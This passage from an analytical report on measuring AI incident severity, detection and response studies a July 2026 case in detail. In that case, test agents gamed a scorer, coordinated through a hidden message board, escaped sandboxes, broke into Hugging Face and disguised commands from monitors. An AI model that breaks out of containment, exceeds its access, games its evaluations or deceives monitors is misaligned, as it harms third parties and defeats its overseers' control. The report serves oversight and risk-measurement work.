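| Frequent small error | 4 (10% a year) | 2 ($10,000) | 8 | $1,000 |
| Rare disaster | 1 (0.1% a year) | 5 ($1 billion) | 5 | $1 million |

The small error scores higher, although its expected loss is a thousand times lower. The ranking is wrong because each step on these scales represents a large and uneven multiple of the step below.

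Which system has the worse average severity rating can depend on the numbers used to label the grades. Suppose one system has three incidents rated 3, and another has incidents rated 1, 1 and 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.33, so the first system looks worse. If we relabel the top grade as 10, the order of the grades is unchanged, but the second system's average rises to 4 and it looks worse instead. A comparison that depends on the choice of labels can't show which system is worse.

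Ordinal ratings are still useful if analysts avoid doing arithmetic on them. They can count how many incidents fall into each grade, or estimate the probability that a harm reaches a given grade. For a grade *k*, Srivastava writes this as:

**P(F) × P(H | F) × P(grade is at least *k* | H, F)**

If a system fails on 1 task in 1,000, a fifth of failures cause harm, and 1 in 50 harms is graded "severe", then multiplying these three probabilities gives about 4 severe harms per million tasks.

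Plain rules can also combine ratings without calculating a score. Srivastava proposes four levels of monitoring, based on consequences rated from 1 to 4. A system with consequences rated 3 or 4 gets the most intensive monitoring if its safeguards are unproven, its evidence is out of date, or harm might occur before detection. A system whose consequences are irreversible or rated 4 always gets at least the second level. He presents the rules as untested defaults, but they make the reason for a system's monitoring level much easier to see than a score of 8 would.

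Kasirzadeh points out that Anthropic's original safety levels were ordinal too. A move from level 2 to level 3 need not represent the same increase in risk as a move from 3 to 4.

### Company and legal definitions of severe harm

Some frameworks and laws quantify the harms they are meant to prevent. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company says it set this high threshold to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address lesser harms.

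The earlier version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used the same dollar amount but referred to severe harm or death to "many individuals", which it said included existential risk. The 2025 definition is more precise about the number of people, but it may not last long. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

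American state laws set much lower thresholds. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figures. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*.

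| Text | People | Money | Required link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first policy (2023) | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Directly caused by an AI model |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Set separately for each capability |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Material contribution |
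| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Material contribution |

If we read "thousands" as 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" as $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times the states' for people and 200 times for money. Each definition treats its two halves as equally serious, which implies a rate of $20 million per person in the state laws and $100 million in this reading of OpenAI's framework. None of the drafters proposed these rates as the value of a life.

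Kasirzadeh objects that companies have not justified their severity thresholds. She asks why a catastrophe should start at 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000, and who has the authority to decide. A company could argue for a higher threshold to avoid stricter rules. She recommends international working groups that would publish reasons for the thresholds and review them regularly.

The history of the state laws gives her some support. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an earlier version of that state's law with a threshold of more than 100 people, and Sidhu and colleagues note that New York also started at 100. Both states later halved the number but kept the $1 billion, which doubled the implied value of each person. New evidence about harm seems unlikely to have caused the change. New York's amendments copied much of California's approach,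 and legislators may have just wanted matching laws.

A threshold on people and money also leaves out a good deal. The New York text has several limits of its own:

- **One incident.** The damage must arise from a single incident. A thousand separate frauds costing $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage without any of them qualifying. FindLaw's copy of a near-identical definition in California's Labor Code has the same condition.
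- **Certain conduct.** The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade human control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that a person closely directs, with AI doing most of the work, appears to fall outside this definition however much it costs.
- **Certain losses.** A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.
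- **Other exclusions.** The definition does not cover information already available in a similar form from a source other than such a model, or lawful activity by the federal government.

The thresholds are also sharp cutoffs. An incident that kills exactly 50 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither test, but one that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody meets the first. The act's definitions do not include a standard for what makes an injury serious. Neither test depends on duration or on whether people can recover.

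These thresholds affect what developers must assess and what they may say in public. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. The threshold for reporting some incidents is far below 50 people. A developer must report losing control of a model if this causes even one death or bodily injury.

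Thresholds also differ in how directly AI must cause the harm. Anthropic's first policy covered only devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened without it. Kasirzadeh considers this too narrow, because AI might contribute to a war or a chain of infrastructure failures without being the direct cause. She also objects that several models, each below a threshold, might exceed it together. The state laws use the phrase "materially contribute", which addresses part of her first objection but leaves courts and regulators to decide how large a contribution is material.

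The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) puts more weight on the character of a risk. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers have to consider whether a risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach, has a significant social or economic impact, can spread at scale, can develop faster than it can be mitigated, and would cause damage that is difficult or impossible to reverse. These factors cover speed and reversibility, which the American thresholds do not. But they specify no amount of damage, so two developers could weigh them honestly and reach different answers.

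### How incident databases rate severity

Databases apply their own categories to harms after the event. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, of which the most relevant to severity comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research centre. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, the scheme separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. But nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database, so users cannot calculate what share of all its incidents reached a given level of severity.

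The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts incidents into seven risk domains with 24 subdomains and uses a language model to help rate them. This makes it practical to rate a large collection consistently. However, a model may give the same report the same rating every time and still be wrong, particularly if the report omits how many people were affected or whether they recovered, as news stories often do.

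To check ratings, researchers usually compare independent raters. Raw agreement can make a severity scale look much more reliable than it is, because most incidents are minor. Suppose two people each label 100 incidents as severe or not severe. They both choose "not severe" for 90 and "severe" for 2, and they disagree about 8, with each of them alone choosing "severe" for 4. They agree on 92 per cent of incidents. But each of them used the label "severe" 6 times, so chance alone would produce agreement of:

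0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is then:

**(0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29**

This is poor agreement, because the raters agreed on only two of the 10 incidents that at least one of them considered severe. For a scale with several grades, weighted kappa gives partial credit when the raters' grades are close.

The incident studies by Shaffer Shane and colleagues and by Bajaj both report agreement figures, but neither measures agreement on severity alone. In Shaffer Shane and colleagues' study of scheming posts, agreement between two experts was 0.70, but their score combined the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour. A well-documented minor incident and a poorly documented major one could therefore get the same score. Bajaj's second annotator checked the type of failure but did not rate severity.

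### What uplift trials can show about severity

Developers have no outcomes to rate for harms that have not happened, so they rely on measures of a model's capability. One of the stronger measures is a human-uplift trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without help from an AI model and compare how many succeed. Because assignment is random, any large difference probably comes from the AI rather than from the participants. These trials also measure what people achieve with a model, which automated tests of its answers do not.

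An uplift trial measures success at a task, so it gives evidence about only part of the probability that an attempt succeeds, the middle term in the misuse formula. It does not measure how many people would try to build a weapon, or how many would die if one of them succeeded.

Even the middle term requires further assumptions. Suppose a trial finds that AI doubles the success rate on a laboratory task from 10 to 20 per cent, and that a weapon requires five tasks of this kind:

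- If AI helps equally with all five and success on each is independent, the chance of completing them all rises from 1 in 100,000 to 32 in 100,000, a 32-fold increase.
- If AI helps with only one, the chance doubles.
- If the real obstacle is something the trial left out, such as obtaining a restricted material, the chance may not change at all.

The same trial result is consistent with all three.

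Sample size is a further limit. A randomised trial of novices in a biology laboratory, dated February 2026, had 153 participants. In a trial of that size with two equal groups and a 10 per cent success rate without AI, AI would have to raise the success rate to about 28 per cent for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. If AI raised the rate to 15 per cent, the trial would detect the difference only about 15 per cent of the time. A non-significant result would therefore be decent evidence against a very large effect on the tasks tested, but weak evidence against a moderate one, which could matter a great deal if thousands of people have access to the model.

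Novices are also only one group of possible attackers. AI might do little for a beginner who cannot handle laboratory equipment but remove the last obstacle for a trained biologist, or the reverse, so a trial of one group cannot show how much AI would help the other. A trial also covers only the models available when it began, and newer ones may give more help by the time the results are published.

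### Turning a capability result into estimated harm

To estimate harm from a capability result, analysts need quantities that nobody has measured. One method is expert elicitation, in which specialists estimate these quantities numerically. In the simplest version, analysts describe one attack in detail, estimate how often it is attempted and how often it succeeds without the new model, and ask experts how the model's test results would change those figures. They then recalculate the expected loss from the attack using each expert's answers.

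In an invented example, criminals make 50 attempts a year to break into hospital computer systems, 4 per cent succeed, and each success costs $10 million on average, so the expected loss is $20 million a year. The uncertainty enters when three experts use a new model's performance on a hacking test to estimate what the success rate would be if criminals had access to the model.

| Expert | Estimated success rate | Expected loss per year | Loss added by the model |
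|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | $25 million | $5 million |
| B | 8% | $40 million | $20 million |
| C | 20% | $100 million | $80 million |

The experts' estimates differ by a factor of 4, but the added losses they imply differ by a factor of 16, because most of expert A's figure is loss that would have occurred anyway. Combining the estimates by taking the median success rate gives an added loss of $20 million, while taking the mean of 11 per cent gives $35 million.

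The test result affects only one column of this calculation. The model might also attract more criminals. If attempts doubled to 100 while the success rate rose to expert B's 8 per cent, the total loss would be $80 million. AI might also change the severity of each success, for example by helping attackers find a hospital's backups before they strike. Asking experts about each term separately shows which disagreement affects the total most.

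Analysts often run thousands of simulations, each time drawing a value for every term from the experts' ranges. This carries the uncertainty through to the final figure but adds no new information about attacks. If all the experts read the same few reports, they may share the same mistake, and their agreement will make the result look more certain than it is. Analysts can test experts on similar questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well, but there are no known answers for attacks that have never happened.

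### Expected, stressed and tail loss

All of these estimates are of expected loss, an average that can be very hard to learn from past incidents. Suppose 999 incidents each caused a loss of $10,000 and one caused a loss of $1 billion. The mean loss is about $1.01 million, and the 999 smaller losses contribute only about 1 per cent of it.

A random sample of 100 of these incidents has a 90 per cent chance of missing the large one. The sample average is then $10,000, about a hundredth of the true average. Because every loss in that sample is identical, the usual confidence interval has zero width and the estimate looks perfectly precise. In the other 10 per cent of samples, the large loss is present and the average is about $10 million, roughly 10 times the true average.

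Waiting for more incidents is a slow way to learn about rare extreme losses. If each new incident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a billion-dollar one, a company needs to see 2,995 incidents to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one that large. It takes the same number of trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 0.001.

Srivastava therefore keeps expected loss separate from two other quantities. **Stressed loss** is the loss in a stated scenario that is severe but plausible. It needs a list of assumptions but no probability, because the aim is to find out whether an organisation could withstand the event. **Tail loss** describes the worst part of the distribution of losses. Two measures of it are common in finance:

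- **Value at risk** is the loss that a chosen share of cases do not exceed.
- **Expected shortfall** is the average loss in the cases beyond that point.

| Measure for the 1,000 incidents | Result |
|---|---|
| Median loss | $10,000 |
| Expected loss | $1.01 million |
| Value at risk, 99% | $10,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | $100 million |
| Stressed loss, if the scenario is the largest incident | $1 billion |

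Value at risk in this example is only $10,000, because 99.9 per cent of losses are that size, so it does not reflect the one loss of $1 billion. Expected shortfall does, because it averages the 10 worst incidents. Srivastava, however, writes expected shortfall as the average of all losses at or above the value at risk. All 1,000 losses here are at or above $10,000, so his formula would return the ordinary mean of $1.01 million. Averaging the worst 1 per cent directly avoids this problem.

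Both measures depend on knowing the distribution of losses, and an analyst whose sample missed the billion-dollar loss would calculate $10,000 for each. Srivastava accepts a tail figure only where someone can defend the distribution behind it, and otherwise asks for stress scenarios. He wants developers to produce at least one scenario for every high-consequence entry in the register and for any system that can act at scale, even if the expected loss is low.

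Stress scenarios are especially useful when many failures could share a cause. Suppose 50,000 customers use the same AI system, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of losing $10,000. The expected total loss is $500,000 a year. If the failures are independent, about 50 customers lose money in a typical year, and the total nearly always stays below $1 million. But if all the failures come from one shared component, there are no losses in 999 years out of 1,000 and a loss of $500 million in the other. Although the expected loss is the same in both cases, a company that had to cover the losses from a $10 million reserve would survive the independent failures but go bankrupt in the shared one.

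### Losses with no recovery

A company can use an average loss to plan because it expects to survive a bad year and make up the loss later. Some outcomes allow no such recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses three: human extinction, a collapse after which a viable civilisation can never be preserved or restored, and a permanent loss of humanity's influence over its own future. It distinguishes these from disasters, even very large ones, that leave people able to recover.

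Outcomes like these cannot appear in an average of past incidents. Nobody would be left to record human extinction, so the record would show no extinctions whether the risk had been high or low. Permanent collapse or loss of influence could leave people alive to record it, but the absence of past cases is still weak evidence that the risk is low. With a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, there would be about a 90 per cent chance of a century without the event.

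Severity is also hard to quantify, because neither a dollar figure for extinction nor a count of everyone now alive includes the future that would be lost. Srivastava's rule against converting every kind of harm into money is especially relevant here. He also holds that a small expected value never makes a prohibited or irreversible harm acceptable. One objection is that nearly every activity carries some tiny chance of irreversible harm, so a developer still has to decide which chances are small enough to ignore.

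Incident thresholds can miss a permanent loss. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual route in which people hand over more and more important decisions to AI systems until they have no realistic way to take them back. This might involve no deaths, no property damage and no single event that could legally count as an incident, and people might even become richer. Delegation would lead to this outcome only if people also lost the means to reverse it.

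Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability for any of the three outcomes. They break each route into steps, such as harm spreading widely, attempts to intervene failing, and recovery failing, and ask for separate evidence about each. Some of those steps are measurable now. A government could find out how long its regions could supply food and water without computer networks, or whether an agency could still run a service by hand after handing it to an AI system. But it could not calculate the chance that intervention and recovery both fail by multiplying their separate chances of failure, because both may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. A long power failure could disable monitors and delay food deliveries at the same time.

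## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of all three measures

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI and a team of outside researchers later published detailed accounts. With these, we can apply measures of detection, response delay and severity to one real case and see how much the results depend on definitions.

### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. It had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments intended to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also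 took part.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed came from that group. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages, and they used flaws in the same store to reach the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to enter the systems that run its live service.

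The outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. They think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI says they were looking for the solutions.

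The three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and took no payment from it. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the researchers say the report notes any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident, so the dates for what its staff noticed and did come mainly from the company.

### Whether OpenAI detected the failure

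OpenAI had several chances to recognise the problem.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an internal team sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet | OpenAI describes no intervention |
| 27 June | A security monitor flags agents scanning the internal network | Responders trace this to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
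| 5 July | Monitors raise an alert after the package store fails | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control, rebuild the store and block the route they used |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | The next day, OpenAI asks as a customer whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitor flags unusual activity linked to the package store | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |
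| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved elsewhere | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, and the companies match their evidence |

Someone at OpenAI had noticed a signal by late May. On 27 June responders understood part of it and correctly attributed it to the company's own agents. Nobody at OpenAI connected those agents with the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July, and even then the company needed Hugging Face's help. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for the credentials to be revoked and found that they already had been.

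OpenAI detected agents reaching the internet without permission more than six weeks before the break-in, but its monitors missed the break-in itself, so whether this counts as detection depends on which of the two is defined as the failure. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the company says did not contribute to the compromise of Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems that day, the company might have taken longer to learn of the break-in, although Hugging Face's investigators had already found the address of OpenAI's package store.

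Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own. In ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, co-founder Thomas Wolf described how the company's security team saw many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy. The break-in therefore counts as a detected failure in measuring *d*. But a developer that included its victims' discoveries in its own detection rate would overstate how well its monitors work.

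The earlier signals affect other terms in the containment formula. In May and June, OpenAI detected a failure and did not stop it, which lowers *t*. In July it acted before Hugging Face was harmed, but the fix did not last, which lowers *c*. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and within about a day agents had reached the internet by another route. If the company had published only a detection rate, it could have counted all three as successes.

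Poor communication was part of the problem. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about it, or did not grasp its significance, when they dealt with the package store on 5 and 6 July.

Leaving the board in place may also have made later failures more likely. OpenAI trained the research model while agents could use the board and reach the internet, and agents running this model built the new board on 8 July. In one of the model's training runs, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply over time. Assumption A1 is that monitoring does not change how often failures occur. If slow responses let training reward the behaviour, that assumption is wrong here, and an earlier response would have been worth more than the formula implies.

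### How long the response took

The delay ranges from hours to months, depending on where the clock starts and stops.

| Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First known file that agents wrote to the package store without permission, 20 April | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in, 20 July | 91 days |
| Internal team sees internet access, 26 May | same | 55 days |
| Monitor flags network scanning, 27 June | same | 23 days |
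| Break-in at Hugging Face begins, 11 July | same | 9 days |
| Hugging Face announces the break-in, 16 July | same | 4 days |
| Monitor raises an alert, 19 July | Responders begin stopping the runs, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The 55-day figure is the best measure of how long OpenAI took to understand what its agents could do. The Hugging Face attack did not begin until day 46, so it would be unfair to say that OpenAI ignored it for 55 days. The nine-day figure measures how long attribution took, and is of little use in judging whether anyone could have prevented the harm.

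To judge that, we need the time from onset to containment. If we date onset to when the agents regained internet access, just after midnight UTC on 8 July, they first obtained confidential credentials from Hugging Face's servers about 77 hours later. OpenAI did not begin stopping the evaluation until about 282 hours after onset, more than eight days too late to prevent this. The attack was long over by then, and Wijk and colleagues attribute its decline partly to many of the agents' runs having ended.

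The harm-onset window was shorter for another victim. About 32 hours after regaining access, agents broke into a system that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud computing company. Once they could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they took under 13 hours to gain high-level control across several groups of machines. A team that took a day to respond to that first command would have been too late to prevent most of this.

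Wolf also said that Hugging Face's usual analysis tool relied on a closed AI model, whose safety restrictions stopped it from examining the attack. The company tried several models before switching to an open one that it could adapt. Safeguards against misuse can therefore also lengthen defenders' response delay.

Reuters' earlier timeline, in The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, relied largely on unnamed sources. It put the escape attempt at around 9 July and OpenAI's discovery of its own role at some point after 16 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked to describe them. OpenAI's technical report later supported most of these dates. But according to the report, agents had reached the internet by 8 July, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, though only as a customer. Reuters put the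 first conversation about the hack at around 20 July. It is unclear whether the spokeswoman was referring to these differences.

None of these delays can be calculated from the incident's entry in a public database. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI told the public.

### The goals OpenAI adopted afterwards

OpenAI responded by expanding its use of automatic monitors that examine a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. It set these goals:

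- **Coverage.** Monitors should cover every workload in which a model is connected to tools.
- **Notification.** Security and research staff should receive a notification within 30 minutes after concerning activity is surfaced. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour.
- **Decision.** If the people paged cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

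OpenAI was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page.

The third goal is probably the most important change. On 27 June responders let the run continue even though they knew roughly what the agents were doing. Under the new rule, doubt is a reason to pause. That will cause more unnecessary interruptions, but pausing a test is less disruptive than most kinds of containment.

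If staff met both time limits, they would pause the activity within about an hour of the first signal. On 19 July, a pause that early would have come before agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of an underlying machine. Both happened more than two hours after the alert, during the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the runs.

The time limits start when a monitor flags something, so they don't restrict how long a failure can go unnoticed. The coverage goal might help reduce that time, but it is measured in workloads rather than failures.

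OpenAI says its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident. The agents entered the customer's system at Modal about 44 hours before they first obtained Hugging Face's credentials, so a page "more than a day" ahead could still have come too late to protect that customer. People would also have had to respond more decisively than they did in June.

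Some evidence supports monitoring agents' written reasoning. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent disguised the command it really ran. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and did not seem to be trying to disguise their reasoning. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed altered the logs that its monitors read. The two accounts may concern different logs. Either way, a monitor that reads only a record of commands is easier to deceive if agents can edit that record.

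OpenAI's new process responded too slowly in an early test, if California's account is right. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the safety of its testing. According to the summary of the complaint in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, an agent escaped its sandbox on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. That would be fast detection, but a response about twice as long as the hour that the two time limits allow. No court has ruled on the allegation.

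### Three ways to rate the severity

The intrusion did limited damage. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets with apparent links to ExploitGym or a related benchmark, and it found no effect on its other public models and datasets. Wolf said that the attackers stole no critical data. According to the OECD's entry, they stole no customer data at all, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that agents downloaded a private file from a user's account.

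A rating based on access would be higher. The agents gained administrator-level access to one group of Hugging Face's machines and created a program with high privileges in another. They obtained credentials for its private network, cloud services and internal messaging, and modified a private code repository. Hugging Face supplies files that other organisations build on, so an attacker with this access might have been able to harm many of them too. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* makes a similar point about providers of digital infrastructure, but notes that Hugging Face found no altered public files.

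The same behaviour could have caused more or less harm elsewhere. Agents that broke into another test provider might have copied a few more answers. If they had believed that the answers were on a hospital's network, and had disrupted its records while searching, patients might have died. The table shows how an analyst might grade the incident on a scale of minor, moderate, serious and extreme.

| What the analyst rates | Main evidence | Possible grade |
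|---|---|---|
| Damage done | Stolen code and credentials, five datasets accessed | Moderate |
| Access gained | Administrator-level access at a company that many others rely on | Serious |
| Same behaviour elsewhere | An imagined target and an imagined response | Moderate to extreme |

The containment formula should include only the damage done. But that damage would be a poor basis for deciding how carefully to test the next model, because no OpenAI safeguard limited it. The agents were seeking information about a test and had little reason to destroy anything. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the intrusion the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models. This compares the intrusion with OpenAI's other known cases but does not rate it on a scale of harm.

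### Other cases, and the ones nobody found

Three other incidents from 2026 have dates that allow a rough comparison.

| Incident | Began | Later event | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models access Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI's access becomes known to the government, 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's evaluation incidents | From April | Anthropic discloses them, 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
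| Google's incident | May | Google confirms it, September | 3 to 5 months |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 July | OpenAI discloses its role, 21 July | 10 days |

The intervals in the table don't show that OpenAI handled the Hugging Face case ten times better than the others. One interval ends with notice to a government and the rest end with a public statement, and a company may know about an incident long before it says anything. Hugging Face had also announced the break-in itself, which gave OpenAI a lead it lacked in other cases.

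Harm can occur quickly even when delays are long. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that in one of the Anthropic cases, a Claude model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in the roughly one hour it was available.

Every case here has been discovered, as in Bajaj's set of incidents, so the longest delays are missing. Suppose ten incidents begin in June, and investigators discover five after 30 days and five after 300. A list compiled in November would include only the first five, giving an average delay of 30 days instead of the true average of 165.

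California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that public lists of incidents may be incomplete. It alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 cases. If so, the public knew of at most about a third. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details about the "full universe of incidents". OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

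Even a complete list from OpenAI would contain only the losses of control that somebody noticed. The Hugging Face attack was conspicuous because hundreds of agents made parallel and sometimes clumsy attempts. Both companies might have missed a single agent that worked slowly and used a valid password. Conspicuous attacks like this one don't show how many such cases there are or how severe they are.

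## When a safety measurement becomes a target

Under the goals OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face intrusion, staff who receive a page should pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This should shorten response times, but it could also tempt a busy engineer to dismiss an uncertain alert just before the deadline. If that became common, the company would record short response times even when its agents continued activities that should have been paused. This risk is hypothetical for OpenAI, but organisations in other fields have distorted their own measurements in similar ways.

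This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is too sweeping, because some targets do improve the thing that matters. Anyone writing a safety framework therefore needs to know how a target can fail and how much pressure people can be under to meet it before it does.

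### Four ways a target can fail

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant set out four mechanisms behind the law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing AI systems that are part of the world they reason about, briefly defines them.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when a proxy tracks the goal imperfectly, so selecting the highest score partly selects for luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 monitors on 50 planted failures, and each monitor's true detection rate is 80 per cent. The best score among the 20 will be about 90 per cent on average, so a developer that publishes it will overstate *d* by about 10 percentage points, even without cheating. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest kind to correct, since a statistician can estimate how much of a high score is luck.

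*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when pressure pushes a system outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. Suppose a team cuts its average response from ten hours to two. The timely response probability *t* rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the containment probability *c* falls from 0.8 to 0.75, so the team contains 60 per cent of detected failures instead of 48 per cent. Managers then demand a ten-minute response, and engineers start shutting down the first machine they find without looking for others. This raises *t* to 0.95 but lowers *c* to 0.4, so the team contains only 38 per cent of detected failures. The team could not have predicted this decline from the records of the first improvement.

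*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy does not change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of an AI system trained to write better answers. Longer answers may tend to be better because both length and quality come from having more to say, but rewarding length only makes answers longer. The same problem can affect measures of severity. If companies with few minor incidents also have few severe ones, careful engineering may explain both. A company that reduces minor incidents by filtering out rude replies does not reduce the risk of a severe incident caused by an agent with access to too many systems.

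*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when someone deliberately manipulates the proxy. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes electricity markets that set prices by known rules. A power station's owner can time maintenance to move those prices in its favour, as Enron did. Similarly, a developer that wanted a high detection rate could plant only failures that its monitor already catches.

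The AI system can also manipulate the measurement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not test this in 2022 because its models were too weak to try it. By July 2026, some agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym test were disguising their commands to fool an automatic scorer.

### When pressure on a proxy helps and when it harms

Mathematicians have tried to work out when a proxy stops being useful. They write the proxy as the goal plus an error, and represent optimization pressure by keeping only the cases whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes four outcomes.

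| Outcome | What happens as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The average value of the goal stays below some limit short of its maximum |
| Strong | The average value of the goal falls to its minimum |

In the benign case, raising the threshold selects a better group overall, even though the remaining scores become so similar that the differences between them carry little information about the goal.

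The outcome depends largely on how common very large errors are. Some quantities, such as adult height, have light tails, meaning extreme values are so rare that nobody is ten times as tall as average. Others, such as wealth, have heavy tails, and a few people have thousands of times the average.

Suppose a developer scores many candidate AI systems for safety. True safety varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the test's ordinary error has a standard deviation of 5, and both follow a bell curve. A stricter threshold then always selects safer systems. Now suppose one system in 1,000 also triggers a bug in the test that adds 100 points to its score, a crude version of a heavy tail.

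- Systems that score more than 20 points above average are truly about 19 points safer than average, because few of them owe their score to the bug.
- Systems that score more than 80 points above average are less than 1 point safer, because almost all of them owe their score to the bug.

Moderate pressure helped in this example, but further pressure eliminated the gain. If the bug mainly affected unsafe systems, perhaps because they had learned to tamper with the test, the top scorers would be less safe than average.

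The formal results follow the same pattern. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) assumed that a measure's error is independent of the goal. They found that Goodhart's law has only a very weak effect when the errors follow a bell curve. When the error has a thicker tail than the goal, and both tails shrink slowly enough, higher scores among the top scorers go with worse results.

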